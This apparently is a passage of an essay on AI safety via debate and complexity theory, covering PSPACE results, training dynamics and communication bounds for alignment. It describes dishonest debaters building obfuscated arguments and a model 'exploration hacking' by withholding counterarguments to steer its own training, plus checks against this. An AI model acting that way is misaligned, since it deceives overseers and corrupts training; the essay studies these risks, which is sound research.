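Questions that are hard for a program can also be easy for a person. Aaronson's example is a formula stating that 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes with no two sharing a hole. People see at once that this is impossible, but the SAT algorithms of 2011 would have tried one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponentially many steps on formulas of this kind.

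Aaronson replies in part that many theorists now study how hard problems are on average. But an average requires a probability distribution over questions, and he admits that the questions that normally arise are difficult to define.

The worst case also matters in debate because the debaters help choose the questions. Half of all whole numbers are even, so a random number is often easy to start factoring, but anyone can make a hard case by multiplying two large primes. A dishonest debater can likewise build an obfuscated argument out of hard cases. Good performance on typical questions is therefore weak evidence of good performance on the questions a judge will face at the end of a debate.

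### Debaters that could exist

Premise 3 is false if it refers to every problem in PSPACE and the usual beliefs about physics and computation are right. Aaronson assumes that no physical device can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), he reviews proposals for such devices, including quantum computers, and doubts that any would work. Grover's algorithm, for example, lets a quantum computer search $2^{100}$ possibilities in roughly $2^{50}$ steps, which is far fewer, but the number of steps still grows exponentially. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) uses the same assumption to judge a theory of physics implausible if it would allow such a device.

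The assumption is unproven and stronger than P ≠ NP. If it holds, no machine can solve PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time either, because PSPACE contains NP. Aaronson and John Watrous proved that a polynomial-time computer able to send data back in time could solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, which gives some idea of how powerful the debaters in the theorem must be.

The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE doesn't predict what AI systems will be able to do. Irving and colleagues give the debaters unlimited computing power so that the only limit left is the supervision signal, the judge's verdicts. The theorem therefore shows what a judge could supervise if such debaters existed.

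AI systems' advantage over people may also differ in kind from the one in the theorem. Lechner and colleagues think it probably comes less from computation than from learning facts about the world. They suggest that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to solve an NP-hard problem because it has learned which cases occur in nature. Buhl and colleagues worry that some truths can be known only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. A debater might reach such a truth but be unable to defend it step by step.

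### From a winning strategy to a trained model

Training may not find an honest winning strategy, even where one exists and a computer could carry it out. Debate has one advantage here because it is zero-sum. Aaronson explains that an algorithm can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its payoff table, whereas finding one is probably intractable for two-player games in general. But even if each debater makes only a single 100-bit statement, without seeing the other's, the payoff table has $2^{100}$ rows and $2^{100}$ columns.

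Irving and colleagues describe how training could cycle. Once both debaters become honest, neither practises exposing lies, so they lose the skill. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents this.

A model might also influence its own training through *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding certain winning strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, it may withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues have no reliable way to rule this out, but they propose freezing Alice and training Bob further as one check. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back.

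Premise 5 needs a separate argument, because a model that was honest in training may behave differently in use. Buhl and colleagues would continue the debate training during use and deploy the agent only where a few errors can't do much damage. Their hypothetical agent works in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the developers reset after each task. Buhl and colleagues can't tell where human judgment fails, so they assume that every remaining error has the worst possible effect. As Holland, Zhu and Xue point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a correct verdict does not limit what else the transcript conveys.

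### What such theorems are good for

Aaronson does not think that these criticisms justify dismissing complexity theory whenever its conclusions are unwelcome. Even an imperfect analysis can "clarify the choices". His example is someone who believes that quantum computers will never be faster than ordinary ones at anything practical. That person has to maintain one of the following:

- quantum mechanics is false or incomplete;
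- ordinary computers have fast algorithms for every problem that quantum computers solve fast;
- the overheads of quantum computing cancel its advantage at every useful size;
- at least one of these must be true, for some general reason.

Similarly, the debate theorem implies that someone who expects debate to fail at a task that a program could fully specify must believe that the judge will get the final check wrong, that the honest debater will be unable to find the flaw, or that training will not produce an honest debater that looks for it. Researchers can investigate each of these claims, and someone who expects debate to succeed has to deny all three.

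Proofs also show which assumptions a result depends on. The PSPACE theorem doesn't account for obfuscated arguments because it assumes that Bob always knows which half is false, and later protocols replaced this assumption. Other proofs prevent wasted effort. After the random-oracle result, for example, nobody needs to look for a single-prover protocol that works for every black-box judge.

Negative results often carry over to real systems better than positive ones. If an honest debater with unlimited power can't convince the judge, a weaker one can't either, as long as the opponent stays the same. This reasoning fails when the impossibility proof relies on a liar with unlimited power. Verde's fingerprints, for instance, are useless against such a liar but work well against a real computing provider.

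### The cost of agreeing on what people want

Debate theorems take the judge's standard as given. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studies how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree on what is desirable. In this model, $N$ agents estimate $M$ objectives. Each task has at most $D$ possible states, and each objective gives every state a score from 0 to 1. The agents are rational and cooperative but start with different beliefs. They exchange messages until, with probability above $1-\delta$, their estimates for each objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

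For two agents and one objective, Nayebi proves that the number of messages they need is at most

$$O\!\left(D+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right)$$

If 40 yes-or-no features describe a state, $D$ is about 1.1 trillion. An earlier theorem by Aaronson gives a bound of $O(1/(\delta\varepsilon^2))$, which does not depend on $D$, for two agents who start with the same beliefs. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the assumption of shared beliefs. Nayebi's bound shows that about $D$ messages are enough, but it does not show that the agents need that many.

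Nayebi also proves a lower bound of $\Omega(MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits, where $\Omega$ means "at least, up to a constant factor". In the proof, each agent privately holds a number, and the objective is a scaled sum of all the numbers. If an agent sends too few bits, the others can't estimate the sum. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=0.1$, two agents need at least 9 bits per objective. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, concludes that no amount of computing power avoids such overhead once there are enough objectives or agents.

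The factor $N^2$ is doubtful because the proof adds up the communication for every pair of agents, even though one message can serve many pairs. In the example with the sum, 100 agents form 4,950 pairs but need only 198 messages if 99 of them send rounded numbers to the hundredth, who sends the total back to each.

The factor $M$ arises for a simpler reason, which is that unrelated objectives each need some communication of their own. At 9 bits each, a million objectives would take about a megabyte, so the amount of communication becomes impractical only when the number of objectives is exponential. This is again a worst case, because many human preferences are related and an AI system could learn them together.

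Debaters never have to agree, because the judge decides between them, although Nayebi treats debate as a special case in which two agents have to agree exactly. In the PSPACE theorem everyone also sees the same question, so the debaters have no private information to exchange. Nayebi's bounds therefore don't limit how short a debate can be. They are relevant to premise 2, because someone has to convey what people want before any judge can apply it.

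### Questions to ask about a new theorem

1. Who chooses the judge, and does that person already have to know how to break the question down?
2. What does the honest side have to compute, and how long would that take on a real machine?
3. Does the guarantee hold against every dishonest opponent, or only against one with limited computing power?
4. How many wrong verdicts does the proof allow, and can an opponent choose where they occur?
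5. Does the proof work when the judge is a black box? If it doesn't, can someone write the whole task as a program?
6. What do the bounds come to for a question of the intended length, with all constants included?
7. Does the guarantee cover every question or only an average? If it is an average, can the debaters steer towards questions that are rare in it?
8. Which steps depend on an unproven conjecture, and has anyone refuted it since?
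9. Does a known training method find the required strategies, and what would developers see if it didn't?
10. When an assumption fails, does the protocol give no answer or a wrong one?
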